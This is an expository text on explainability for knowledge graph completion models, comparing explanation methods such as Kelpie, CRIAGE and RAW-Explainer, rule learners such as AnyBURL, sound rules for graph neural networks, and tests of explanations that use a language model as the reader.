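
Lonardi and colleagues compared the four methods using ComplEx on FB15k-237. They took 50 random test triples that the model ranked first and found a necessary explanation for each. Then they removed all the explanations from the training data at once and retrained the model. They also ran a version of Kelpie restricted to one triple. The last column of the table gives Rossi and colleagues' results for 100 ComplEx predictions on the same graph.

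| Method | Mean number of triples | Mean worsening of rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Still first | Still first, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% | 41% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% | 66% |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% | 56% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% | Not tested |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% | 91% |

Kelpie did the most damage, but it used nearly four times as many triples. Neither Kelpie nor Data Poisoning has a better trade-off between damage and number of triples than the other, but Data Poisoning has a better one than the remaining three methods.

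After Kelpie's removals, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first. By Rossi and colleagues' definition, Kelpie failed to find a necessary explanation for any of the 36. Lonardi and colleagues' definition requires only the largest effect available, so triples that make almost no difference can satisfy it. A user who sees such an explanation should also see the size of its effect.

One possible reason is that these predictions rest on redundant evidence. Rossi and colleagues describe a model's prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales. Removing the fact that Penarth is in South Wales did not change the prediction, because the graph also placed it in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, but removing all three facts did. With five such facts, Kelpie's limit of four might not have been enough.

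Some predictions may hardly depend on facts about the subject. Rossi and colleagues note that biases in FB15k-237 make many answers easy to guess. A model that has learned that net worth is nearly always in US dollars can predict the currency for a particular actor with very little information about that actor. They suggest this is why every method did worse on FB15k-237 than on other graphs. With ComplEx, only 2% of predictions on WN18RR and 4% on YAGO3-10 still ranked first after the facts Kelpie selected were removed.

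The methods may also miss facts that matter. Kelpie searches only among facts about the subject, and its estimates come from copies rather than full retraining. Its explanations averaged 3.92 triples, so it nearly always reached its limit and rarely found a shorter set that met its threshold. The comparison can't show how many of the 36 predictions had a better explanation elsewhere in the graph.

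The most obvious explanation for the gap between 41% in 2022 and 72% in 2025 is the new training settings for ComplEx. Lonardi and colleagues changed them because, with the original ones, the model's loss on validation data rose during training. The gap is too large to be a likely result of sampling. It also doesn't seem to come from a mistake in the earlier work, since Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, reran those experiments and got similar numbers. If the new settings are the cause, how much a prediction depends on a few facts can vary considerably between two versions of the same embedding.

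Retraining also changes some predictions by chance. Wehner and colleagues saw this when they retrained other embeddings on the same graph without removing any facts. Lonardi and colleagues don't report retraining without removals, but only two predictions lost first place after CRIAGE's removals, so chance probably had a small effect here.

The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Data Poisoning beats the one-triple version of Kelpie on mean worsening of rank but loses on mean reciprocal rank, where lower is better in this test. Lonardi and colleagues show how this can happen with an invented example. Two predictions both start at rank 2, and three methods change their ranks as follows:

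| Method | New ranks | Total worsening | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 8 | 6 | 0.31 |
| Second | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Third | 2 and 4 | 2 | 0.38 |

The second and third methods do the same total damage, but the second looks better when measured by mean reciprocal rank. The first looks only slightly better than the second by this measure, although it does three times as much damage. Mean reciprocal rank emphasizes the top of the list, which makes sense for testing link prediction but less clearly for testing explanations.

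Mean worsening of rank has the opposite weakness, since one large fall can dominate it. Judging from CRIAGE's figures, one of its two affected predictions fell by one place and the other by six. Without the six-place fall, its mean would have been 0.02 instead of 0.14. Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together with the length of the explanations, and starting from predictions with the same rank. Barile and colleagues complain that the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate explanations.

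### Masking facts in a graph neural network

Graph neural networks such as NBFNet avoid much of this difficulty, because one can delete a fact and run the same network again.

One can also weaken a fact without deleting it. GNNExplainer, an early method from 2019, gives each link a mask between 0 and 1 that scales the information passing along it. It adjusts the masks to preserve the prediction while keeping as few links as possible. For Ana, it might give 0.9 to the two links that lead through Ben to Catholic, and 0.1 to the two that lead through Dan. It has to adjust the masks from scratch for every prediction, and the links it keeps may not form a path.

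*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) addresses both problems. It trains a small neural network to predict the masks, so it can explain new queries without starting from scratch. It also simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the query's entity and the model's leading answers. Training rewards high mask values on links between the most visited entities and penalises them elsewhere, which encourages connected explanations. On WN18RR, explanations of 1,000 links averaged 1.39 separate pieces, compared with 8.66 for PG-Explainer, an older method that also learns to predict masks.

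To test the explanations, Kubo and colleagues gave NBFNet only the chosen links and measured how well it ranked the true answer. This tests sufficiency directly and needs no retraining. The table compares RAW-Explainer with a simple random walk that starts from the query's entity and learns nothing from the model.

| Graph | RAW-Explainer, 25 links | RAW-Explainer, 100 links | RAW-Explainer, 1,000 links | Random walk, 100 links | Whole graph |
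|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.455 | 0.499 | 0.521 | 0.462 | 0.551 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.299 | 0.047 | 0.422 |
| NELL-995 | 0.340 | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.394 | 0.462 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.578 |

(The figures are mean reciprocal ranks, so higher is better. Those in the last column are for validation queries and the others for test queries, so they are only roughly comparable.)

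RAW-Explainer beat the other methods at most explanation sizes. On WN18RR, explanations of 25 links preserved most of NBFNet's performance. On FB15k-237, even explanations of 1,000 links, which are too long for people to read, fell well short of that performance. RAW-Explainer was also fairly fast, taking 128 minutes to explain the FB15k-237 test queries, compared with 9,577 minutes for the slowest method.

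The random walk did surprisingly well for a method that ignores the model, and slightly beat RAW-Explainer on NELL-995 at 100 links. When Kubo and colleagues gave it the same settings as RAW-Explainer on WN18RR, including the model's top answers as starting points, it scored 0.498 at 100 links, compared with RAW-Explainer's 0.499. On that graph, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing well-connected links near the query and the likely answers, and very little from the learned masks.

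The main test measures support for the true answer, even when NBFNet ranks another answer first, so an explainer gets no credit for finding the facts that led the network to a mistake. In a separate test on WN18RR, Kubo and colleagues compared NBFNet's results on the explanation with its results on the whole graph. With 50-link explanations from RAW-Explainer, the true answer's reciprocal rank changed by 0.126 on average, the smallest change for any method at that size.

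A bad prediction from a graph of 25 links is also hard to interpret, because such a graph is very unlike the one on which NBFNet trained. The explanation may lack important facts, or the network may just perform poorly on so small a graph. Kubo and colleagues tested this by deleting links at random. On NELL-995, deleting 10% of the links reduced NBFNet's mean reciprocal rank from 0.462 to 0.130. For a second version of the network, trained on graphs with missing links, it fell only from 0.472 to 0.455. The remaining links must still have contained nearly all the information needed, so most of the first network's drop came from its lack of training on incomplete graphs.

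RAW-Explainer therefore evaluates its masks during training with a network that was itself trained on graphs with missing links. In those graphs, links far from the query's entity are more likely to be missing, because useful evidence is usually nearby. However, the final test still uses the original NBFNet. The comparison is fair because every explainer has the same problem, but a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is insufficient.

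### Dependence without mechanism

These explanations show what a prediction depends on, but not how the model produces it. If removing Ben's religion from the training data drops Catholic to fifth place, Ana's predicted religion depended on that fact. The user still doesn't know how training turned the fact into a position for Ana's vector. Similarly, masks show which links NBFNet's prediction depends on, but not what the model computes from them. Neither kind of explanation makes a model simulatable or decomposable in Lipton's sense.

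They fit the explanation view better. By Doran and colleagues' definition, a model that comes with a list of facts is comprehensible, even if those facts don't matter to the model. The tests above check whether they do. Wehner and colleagues therefore tie faithfulness to necessary explanations.

On the prediction view, the gain in interpretability is narrow. A user with a necessary explanation can predict how one answer would change if certain facts had been missing, but she may have no idea how the model would answer a different query. She can predict somewhat more from Kelpie's transferred facts, for example that the model would probably also classify Ben's other children as Catholic.

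People often want to know what a prediction depends on. A chemist can use a necessary explanation to check whether a predicted reaction would have ranked lower if the training data had lacked some other reaction. Such an explanation can also reveal that a prediction was made for a bad reason. Rossi and colleagues point out that people would trust a prediction of Barack Obama's nationality more if it depended on his birth in Honolulu than on his being left-handed.

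The answer is less exact than the bank's advice to reduce a debt by $2,000, which the bank can check by running the same model on a changed application. Removing a training fact from an embedding means training a new model, so the result describes the data and the training procedure rather than the particular model that made the prediction. The result also doesn't establish anything about the world. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a newly recorded interaction between two drugs raises the score of a predicted treatment, but experiments would be needed to find out whether patients do any better.

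## Relational models built to be readable

One can use a relational model that people can read instead of explaining an embedding. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024) distinguish these two approaches in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*. They call a model interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions, so the explanation comes from the model itself and is faithful to it. They use "explainable AI" to mean separate methods that relate a black box's outputs to its inputs, with no guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the model.

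Schramm and colleagues count three kinds of model for knowledge graphs as interpretable: rule learners, models that search for a path to the answer, and embeddings with some readable part. The boundary is not always clear. DeepPath picks an answer with TransE and then looks for a path that links it to the query. Schramm and colleagues say that it lacks the required faithfulness because these two steps are separate. CrossE also predicts with an embedding first and finds supporting paths afterwards, but they list it as interpretable.

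MINERVA avoids this problem by training an agent to walk through the graph from the query's entity and taking the entity where it stops as the answer. The path therefore produces the answer, but a neural network chooses each step, and users can't read how it makes those choices. Training rewards the agent only for reaching the right entity, so it can also learn paths that get there by accident.

### Learning rules with AnyBURL

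Rule learners come closest to the kind of model Rudin recommends. The rules that AnyBURL uses to explain embeddings can also make predictions without one. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe how it learns them:

1. **Sample a path.** AnyBURL picks a known triple, such as (Ed, speaks, Dutch), and walks at random from one of its entities. One walk leads from Ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and on to Dutch, a language of that country.
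2. **Generalise it.** Replacing the names with variables gives a Horn rule: *if x lives in a, and y is a language of a, then x speaks y.*
3. **Estimate the rule's confidence.** This is the share of the rule's predictions that the training graph contains.
4. **Keep or drop the rule.** In the 2020 experiments, a rule needed a confidence above 0.0001 and at least two correct predictions on the training graph.

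AnyBURL repeats these steps until it reaches its time limit. Some of its rules name particular entities. For example, if a walk leads from Ed to his wife Lisa and then to her birthplace, one resulting rule is that anyone whose spouse was born there speaks Dutch.

If the conditions of the rule about parents hold for 40 pairs of a person and a religion, and the graph contains the predicted triple for 30 of them, the rule's confidence is 30/40, or 0.75. AnyBURL would compute a slightly different figure because it tests only a sample of cases and smooths the result to keep rules with very few cases from getting extreme scores.

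The other ten predictions aren't necessarily wrong, since the graph is incomplete. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes an alternative confidence measure from AMIE, an older rule learner. This measure counts a prediction as wrong only if the graph records a different religion for that person. If six of the ten predictions are about people with no recorded religion, the confidence rises to 30/34, or 0.88.

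Some rules look more accurate than they are because two of their variables can stand for the same entity. An example is the rule that if x and w have the same parent, and w has religion z, then x has religion z. It is meant to predict a person's religion from a sibling's, but if w can be the same person as x, it also predicts people's religion from their own, and those predictions are always right. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, this requirement reduced one set of 2,004 high-confidence rules to 215, and Hits@1 rose from 0.739 to 0.938. AnyBURL doesn't print the requirement with its rules, so a reader has to know about it.

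### Combining the rules

Several rules often predict the same answer. Suppose the rule about parents, with a confidence of 0.75, and the rule about spouses, with 0.6, both predict that Ana is Catholic. Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, define the two most common ways to combine them. One takes the maximum, 0.75. The other, called noisy-or, gives:

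*1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9*

The choice between the maximum and noisy-or can change the prediction. If a single rule with a confidence of 0.8 predicts that Ana is Mormon, Mormon ranks first under the maximum, but Catholic ranks first under noisy-or.

Betz and colleagues show that the two methods make opposite assumptions. If each confidence is the probability that a rule is right, noisy-or gives the probability that at least one rule is right when the rules are independent. The maximum gives the probability that at least one rule is right when the rules overlap as much as possible, so that the rule about spouses is right only when the rule about parents is too.

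Real rules usually fall somewhere in between. A graph might record both that Ben is Ana's parent and that Ana is Ben's child. If two rules used these links and each had a confidence of 0.6, noisy-or would count the same evidence twice and raise the score to 0.84. *SAFRAN* (2021), a paper on another rule-based method, gives this kind of redundancy as the reason noisy-or does worse than the maximum in practice. With the maximum, however, answers tie whenever their best rules have the same confidence. A version called Max+ breaks ties by comparing the next-best rules.

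The formula used to combine the rules' confidences strongly affects the model's accuracy. With the same AnyBURL rules for YAGO3-10, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.456 with noisy-or, 0.477 with the maximum and 0.566 with Max+. Applying noisy-or to only the five most confident rules gave 0.560. Someone who had read every rule would still need to know the formula to predict the model's answers.

### Accuracy compared with embeddings

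Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, compare AnyBURL with seven embeddings and several other models. The table shows some of the mean reciprocal ranks:

| Model | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.313 | 0.227 | 0.303 |
| ComplEx | 0.348 | 0.477 | 0.337 |
| RESCAL | 0.357 | 0.468 | 0.317 |
| AnyBURL, Max+ | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.316 |
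| AnyBURL, noisy-or on the top five rules | 0.348 | 0.498 | 0.320 |
| AnyBURL, learned combination | 0.365 | 0.500 | 0.348 |
| A*Net | 0.411 | 0.549 | Not reported |

(CoDEx-M comes from Wikidata and Wikipedia. RESCAL is an early embedding, and A*Net is a graph neural network.)

With Max+, AnyBURL beats every embedding on WN18RR but only TransE on the other two graphs. A linear model that learns how to combine the rules beats every embedding on all three graphs. All the rule-based versions score well below A*Net.

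Rules do even better on very large graphs. On Wikidata5M, which has over 20 million training triples, AnyBURL reached 0.353 in under five hours, while the best earlier system, an ensemble that included ComplEx, took about ten days to reach 0.336. On the full Freebase graph, AnyBURL reached 0.711, compared with 0.678 for a carefully tuned ComplEx model. This is partly because embeddings need extensive tuning, which takes a lot of computation at this scale, whereas AnyBURL ran with nearly the same settings on every graph.

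Two of the three people who made this comparison also developed AnyBURL, though Meilicke and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which an earlier version performed on a par with the best models of the time. FB15k-237 was also built so that its test set contains no triples between entities already linked in the training set. AnyBURL takes advantage of this by not predicting such triples, which improves its results on that dataset by about 2%.

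Still, choosing rules over embeddings seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, which agrees with Gusmão and colleagues' result on NELL186. The loss is larger compared with the best graph neural networks, roughly 0.05 on the two graphs where A*Net has results.

### How readable a large set of rules is

For these results, AnyBURL learned 97,329 rules on WN18RR, 5.08 million on FB15k-237 and 7.41 million on CoDEx-M. At ten seconds per rule, reading all the FB15k-237 rules would take about 19 months without a break.

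Many of AnyBURL's rules are special cases of others. Besides the general rule that people speak the language of the country they live in, it may learn that people in France speak French and that people in Germany speak German. Meilicke and colleagues argue that it needs both kinds, because the graph may not record France's official language and because the specific rules can be more or less reliable than the general one.

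A single rule is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but the whole model is not. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, so a query about one of them involves about 21,000 rules on average. If the model scores each answer by its maximum rule confidence, a user can check the one rule that determined an answer's score. But to confirm that no other answer should rank higher, she would have to go through every rule with a higher confidence. With noisy-or, she would have to go through every rule that predicts each answer.

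Decomposability is less affected, because a person can state what each rule and each confidence means. It is weaker when a linear model learns how to combine the rules, since a rule's weight then depends on which other rules are in the model. One of the other learned versions represents the rules as vectors and processes them with a transformer, which loses most of the readability that rules provide.

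Algorithmic transparency is partial. The learning steps are easy to understand, but they rely on random walks, so two runs of limited length may not produce the same rules.

A smaller set of rules would be easier to read, and many rules contribute nothing. On UMLS, a medical graph, AnyBURL used only 12,938 of its 20,000 rules, according to *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025). The paper's method uses far fewer rules and keeps, on average, 91% of the full set's best performance. However, it combines the rules with a learned probability model, which a reader would also have to understand.

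Eiter and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They ran AnyBURL for an hour, sorted the rules by support (the number of training triples that a rule predicts correctly), and kept only the top of the list:

| Graph | All rules | Top 1% | About the top 0.1% | Rules in the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.418 | 64 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 2,742 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.320 | 0.311 | 0.265 | 4,954 |
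| FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.295 | 0.200 | 5,338 |

(The middle three columns show mean reciprocal ranks.)

A person could read the 64 rules for WN18RR in about ten minutes, and they do much better than the 0.227 that TransE scored in the 2025 comparison. WN18RR has only 11 relations, so each has about six rules. The result for FB15k-237 is much less favourable, since the model loses 40% of its mean reciprocal rank even with more than 5,000 rules.

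Small sets of rules have to be chosen carefully. Stopping AnyBURL after it had learned 64 rules gave a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.131 on WN18RR, so it has to find many rules before anyone can pick out the good ones. Confidence is a poor guide to which rules to keep. On WN18RR, keeping the 1% of rules with the highest confidence gave 0.356, while keeping the 1% with the highest support gave 0.483. A rule can be right nearly every time it applies but rarely apply, so a reader who looks only at the highest-confidence rules could misjudge how the model usually makes its predictions.

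### Neural networks that learn rules

People can also extract rules from some trained neural networks. Neural LP and its successor DRUM are well-known examples, and Schramm and colleagues class both as interpretable. In the 2025 comparison, DRUM scored 0.343 on FB15k-237, close to the better embeddings, while Neural LP scored only 0.240.

Neural LP turns each relation into a mathematical operation that moves from an entity to its neighbours, so a path becomes a series of operations. At each step the network gives every relation a weight. For queries about religion, suppose the first step gives "parent" a weight of 0.7 and "spouse" 0.3, and the second gives "religion" 0.9 and "nationality" 0.1. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the rule that a person shares a parent's religion, and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the rule that a person shares a spouse's religion. Since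 the weights can take any value, training can adjust them gradually, as in other neural networks.

The extracted rules look like AnyBURL's but may not describe the network correctly. Betz and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Tena Cucala and colleagues that rules extracted from such models predict less accurately and may not derive the same facts as the models.

A mismatch can arise because the network adds up the weights of all the paths that lead to an answer. Suppose it accepts any answer with a total above 0.5. Someone with one Catholic spouse gets 0.27 for Catholic, which is too low, while someone who has been married to two Catholics gets 0.54, which is enough. The Horn rule about spouses can't reproduce this because it checks only whether there is a Catholic spouse, not how many. Including the rule gives the first person an answer that the network rejects, and leaving it out misses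 the answer that the network accepts for the second.

Schramm and colleagues' own definition requires an interpretable model's explanation to be faithful to the model. If Neural LP's rules are not faithful to the network, they are closer to a surrogate, even though they come from the network's weights.

### When rules match a graph neural network

Tena Cucala and co-authors showed in 2022 that certain graph neural networks, which they call monotonic, can be translated into rules in Datalog, a database language based on Horn rules. The rules derive exactly the same facts as the network, so a user can read them as a complete description of its output.

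A network is monotonic if adding facts to the graph can never remove a prediction. Rules also work this way, because a new fact can trigger more rules but can't undo a conclusion. Ordinary networks aren't monotonic, because they can use negative weights. Suppose a Catholic parent adds 2 to the score for Catholic, each Mormon friend subtracts 0.5, and the network predicts Catholic if the total is above 1. Ana has a Catholic parent, so the network predicts that she is Catholic. If we add three Mormon friends to the graph, her score falls to 0.5 and the prediction disappears.

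The rule about parents is therefore not sound for this network. A rule is sound for a model if the model predicts the rule's conclusion on every graph where its conditions hold. One can make the network monotonic by banning negative weights and having each node take the largest of its neighbours' signals instead of their sum, but then no fact can count as evidence against an answer.

One of the standard types of network for knowledge graphs seems to fail this test. This is the main result of *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024). The paper does report sound rules for a variant called MGCN, though not all of them are sensible. One, from a model of Freebase data, is that if y is a sport at the Olympic Games x, then y is the administrative parent of x. The rule is false, but it is faithful to the model, which would draw that conclusion every time. A reader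 who saw it would have found a real fault in the model, whereas an absurd rule from a surrogate might only be the surrogate's mistake.

Networks that average their neighbours' signals need different treatment, because each new neighbour can dilute the signals of the others. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows how to construct a sound rule for a particular prediction from the facts around the entity. These rules can be large in practice, which makes them hard to read and less likely to apply to other graphs. One remedy is to remove facts and build a new rule from the rest, for as long as the network still makes the prediction. Another is to test a much shorter rule first. For Ana, the first rule might include only the fact that she is a person. If that rule isn't sound, the next might add that she has a parent and a spouse, but include no facts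 about them.

A sound rule is therefore not necessarily short. Even an exact translation of a network into rules could be as hard to read as AnyBURL's millions of rules.

### Embeddings with labelled dimensions

Some researchers try to make embeddings more readable by giving each number in an entity's vector a meaning. In *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Chandrahas, Sengupta and colleagues (2017) changed how an embedding is trained. They wanted the entities with the highest values on a dimension to share a trait that a person could name the dimension after.

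They first measured how much more often each pair of entities appears together in text than one would expect by chance. This measure is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. They then added a penalty for each pair to the loss:

*(entity 1 · entity 2 − PMI)²*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. Suppose "PhD" and "Bachelor of Arts" have a PMI of 3 and the dot product of their vectors is 1. The penalty is 4, and training can reduce it by giving both entities higher values on the same dimensions.

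To test the result, Chandrahas and colleagues took the five entities with the highest values on a dimension, added the entity with the lowest value as an intruder, and shuffled them. Three online workers then tried to spot the intruder, and the majority's choice counted. The intruder is easy to spot if the top five belong together. In the new model, one dimension's top entities were Bachelor of Arts, PhD, bachelor's degree, Bachelor of Science and Master of Science. In the ordinary model, a typical list was jurist, pipe organ, USA, Lions Gate Entertainment and UK.

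The workers found the intruder on 84% of the new model's dimensions and 12% of the ordinary model's. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Each figure comes from only 25 dimensions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ranking accuracy fell slightly on FB15k-237, with the mean reciprocal rank dropping from 0.316 to 0.304 and Hits@10 from 48.3% to 46.8%. Accuracy at judging triples true or false rose from 63.2% to 67.6%, perhaps because the model got extra information from the text.

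However, the embedding in this experiment is unusually simple. It scores the subject and the object of a triple separately and adds the two scores. In the query (Ana, religion, ?), Ana's part of the score is the same for every candidate, so the model ranks religions in the same order for everyone. The experiment therefore can't show how much accuracy a model would lose with labelled dimensions if its rankings depended on the subject.

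The dimensions may not be stable between training runs either, so a dimension someone labelled "academic degrees" might have no match in the next run. As with TransE, rotating all the vectors together would change neither the scores nor the loss, even with the new penalty. The penalty probably works by placing related entities close together, so that the top entities in almost any direction have something in common.

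*Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, by Jain, Domingues and colleagues, describes InterpretE, a method in which the user chooses the features that the dimensions will represent before the method computes them. It starts with a trained embedding and a list of these features, such as being born in Europe or having won a certain prize. For each feature, it trains a support vector machine classifier to separate the entities that have the feature from those that don't, using only their vectors. The classifiers then produce a new, shorter vector for each entity, with one dimension per feature.

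Every dimension is named from the start, so nobody has to guess what it means. Someone has to choose the features, which must be common enough in the graph to train a classifier. Jain and colleagues tried having a language model suggest features, but its answers were inconsistent.

Jain and colleagues intend the new vectors for tasks such as grouping similar entities, not for competing with ordinary embeddings at link prediction. The new vectors also reveal little about how the original embedding makes its predictions. If a classifier can tell from TransE's vectors which people were born in Europe, those vectors contain information about birthplace, but TransE may not have used it to predict Ana's religion.

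## Whether explanations of relational models help people

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires an explanation to improve people's performance at a task. A person can follow every step of a Horn rule without getting better at the task it describes.

### Learning from a program's rules

Muggleton and colleagues used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to test whether explanations of relational models help people. Participants couldn't work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but they could apply Metagol's definition of it correctly. Some relations therefore seem hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated.

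Another of their experiments showed that comprehension depends both on a program's complexity and on whether it contains symbols without meaningful names. For example, a rule learner may invent a relation for "parent of a parent" and call it "p1". Anyone who reads a rule about p1 first has to work out that it means "grandparent".

According to Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), people often find rules learned from knowledge graphs hard to interpret, partly because the rules are complex and partly because each graph labels things in its own way. In *Rule2Text*, they use a language model to put the rules into ordinary sentences. Someone then has to check the sentences, since a fluent one may misstate the rule.

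Rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people simple two-player games and gave some participants rules that a program had learned. Some rules made people play significantly better than those who learned on their own, and others made them play significantly worse. They propose that a rule helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it must be simple enough for a person to learn and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. For example, a player trying to remember a long rule about possible replies may miss a winning move that she would otherwise have seen.

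These experiments used a few rules and tasks with clear right answers, so they don't show how people would cope with a knowledge graph model. But the window is a reason to doubt that long explanations help people. The explanations that Gusmão and colleagues' surrogate produced for NELL186, for example, averaged 105 rules.

### Guessing an answer with and without an explanation

Testing explanations on people is slow, and experts in fields such as drug research are hard to recruit. The usual alternative is to remove the facts in an explanation and retrain the model, which involves no users. *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a language model takes the user's place.

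Suppose an embedding completes the query (Nick Mason, record label, ?) with Capitol Records. d'Amato (2025), in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, uses this prediction as an example. The explanation is that Mason belongs to Pink Floyd and that Pink Floyd's label is Capitol Records. LP-DIXIT would test it as follows:

1. Give the reader the query alone and record the guess.
2. Give the reader the query with the explanation and record the new guess.
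3. Compare both guesses with the embedding's answer.

The explanation scores 1 if only the second guess matches, because it helped. It scores −1 if only the first guess matches, because it misled the reader. If both guesses match, or neither does, it scores 0.

An average score over many predictions can hide misleading explanations. Four explanations that make no difference score 0 each. In another set of four, two mislead and score −1 each, and two help and score 1 each. Both sets average 0, but anyone giving the second set to users would first want to know which explanations mislead. GRAINSACK, the software by Barile and colleagues that automates the test, therefore also reports the share of explanations with each score.

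Barile and colleagues used LP-DIXIT and found that the most effective explanations consisted of a single fact. This raises doubts about methods such as Kelpie, whose explanations averaged nearly four facts when Lonardi and colleagues tested them. It also seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' view that one fact explains little without the path it belongs to.

### Six methods compared

In July 2026, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi used the test for a larger comparison in *LPX-AbPoint*. They trained three embeddings on each of four graphs and took 100 correct, first-ranked predictions from each. The reader was Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which chose from the embedding's 20 highest-ranked answers.

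Three of the six methods, CRIAGE, Data Poisoning and the AnyBURL explainer, are the ones that Lonardi and colleagues compared by retraining. The others are newer:

- **Kelpie++** groups similar facts. To explain why an embedding gave the actor Gabourey Sidibe's nationality as American, Kelpie listed two films and a television series. Kelpie++ cited "films she acted in", with six titles, and "television series she acted in", with one. According to d'Amato, it beat Kelpie in tests that measured changes in ranking.
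- **Imagine** proposes facts that the graph lacks. If the graph puts Milan in a group with Rome and Paris, whose members are cities in Italy or France, Imagine considers adding both that Milan is a city in Italy and that it is a city in France.
- **LPX-AbPoint** combines a proposed fact with the graph's schema, which states general truths about types of things. To explain why Nyenrode University is an organisation, it cites the schema's statement that every school is an organisation and proposes that Nyenrode is a school.

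The table shows the results for ComplEx. The first number in each cell is how many of the 100 explanations helped the reader, and the second is how many misled it.

| Method | YAGO3-10-C | YAGO4-20-C | ARCO25-5 | WHOW25-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL explainer | 79 / 0 | 45 / 1 | 63 / 2 | 59 / 2 |
| LPX-AbPoint | 72 / 0 | 40 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 36 / 1 |
| CRIAGE | 70 / 0 | 29 / 4 | 44 / 1 | 47 / 1 |
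| Kelpie++ | 44 / 1 | 12 / 8 | 20 / 5 | 15 / 3 |
| Data Poisoning | 28 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 5 | 12 / 4 |
| Imagine | 3 / 3 | 13 / 1 | 13 / 6 | 15 / 4 |

(The published scores for Imagine on YAGO4-20-C account for only 90 predictions, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

Two of these cells have an average of exactly 0. Data Poisoning on YAGO4-20-C changed the reader's result on 20 predictions, improving ten and worsening ten. Imagine on YAGO3-10-C changed it on only six.

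The AnyBURL explainer consistently beat the other methods, apart from one tie. Barile and colleagues say that LPX-AbPoint consistently beat them too, but CRIAGE helped more often than LPX-AbPoint on WHOW25-5. With the embedding ConvE on ARCO25-5, CRIAGE helped on 69 predictions and LPX-AbPoint on 30. LPX-AbPoint was also slow, taking an average of 57 minutes per explanation in that last case.

CRIAGE did worst in Lonardi and colleagues' retraining test, but here it beat Kelpie++ in all eight comparisons that included both. The two tests used different graphs, and Kelpie++ is not quite the same as Kelpie, but the most likely reason for the change is that the tests measure different things. For Ana's religion, CRIAGE would cite the fact that Ben is Catholic, which shows the right answer to a reader who is choosing from a list of 20. Data Poisoning would cite Ana's link to Ben, which gives the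 reader no information about anyone's religion.

So part of CRIAGE's success may come from naming the answer. A study could test this by giving readers a random fact that contains the answer and measuring how often it helps. GRAINSACK can already generate such random explanations, but the 2026 comparison didn't include them.

The AnyBURL explainer did best even though it ignores the embedding. Its rules and facts can help a reader guess the answer even if the embedding relied on something else. A high score on this test is therefore evidence that an explanation helps readers guess, but not that it is faithful to the model. Anyone choosing a method needs both this test and the retraining test.

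The comparison also weakens the finding about single facts. With ComplEx, Kelpie++ helped more often than Data Poisoning on all four graphs. Kelpie++ could give up to two facts or groups of facts, while Data Poisoning gives one fact. But CRIAGE also gives one fact and did much better than either, so which fact the reader sees seems to matter more than how many.

### A language model as the reader

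A language model may give the right answer without an explanation. Its training data probably included a good deal about Pink Floyd, so it might name Capitol Records unaided, and even an excellent explanation would then score 0. If a reader already knows 60 answers out of 100, an explanation method can help with at most the other 40. A person who had never heard of Nick Mason might find the same explanations very helpful.

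However, prior knowledge was not always the problem in the 2026 comparison. With ConvE on YAGO3-10-C, the AnyBURL explainer helped on 97 predictions, so the reader got at least 97 wrong without it. Guessing at random among the 20 options would get about 95 wrong. Perhaps many of the queries were about what type of thing something is, and the reader gave a sensible type that was more or less specific than the embedding's answer. In that case, the reader mostly learns which wording to use from an explanation that contains the answer.

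A language model can also be less able to use an explanation than the intended user. Many entities in ARCO25-5 and WHOW25-5 have technical identifiers instead of names, and Barile and colleagues suspect that these made the explanations harder for the model to use. A specialist who works with the identifiers every day might not have this trouble.

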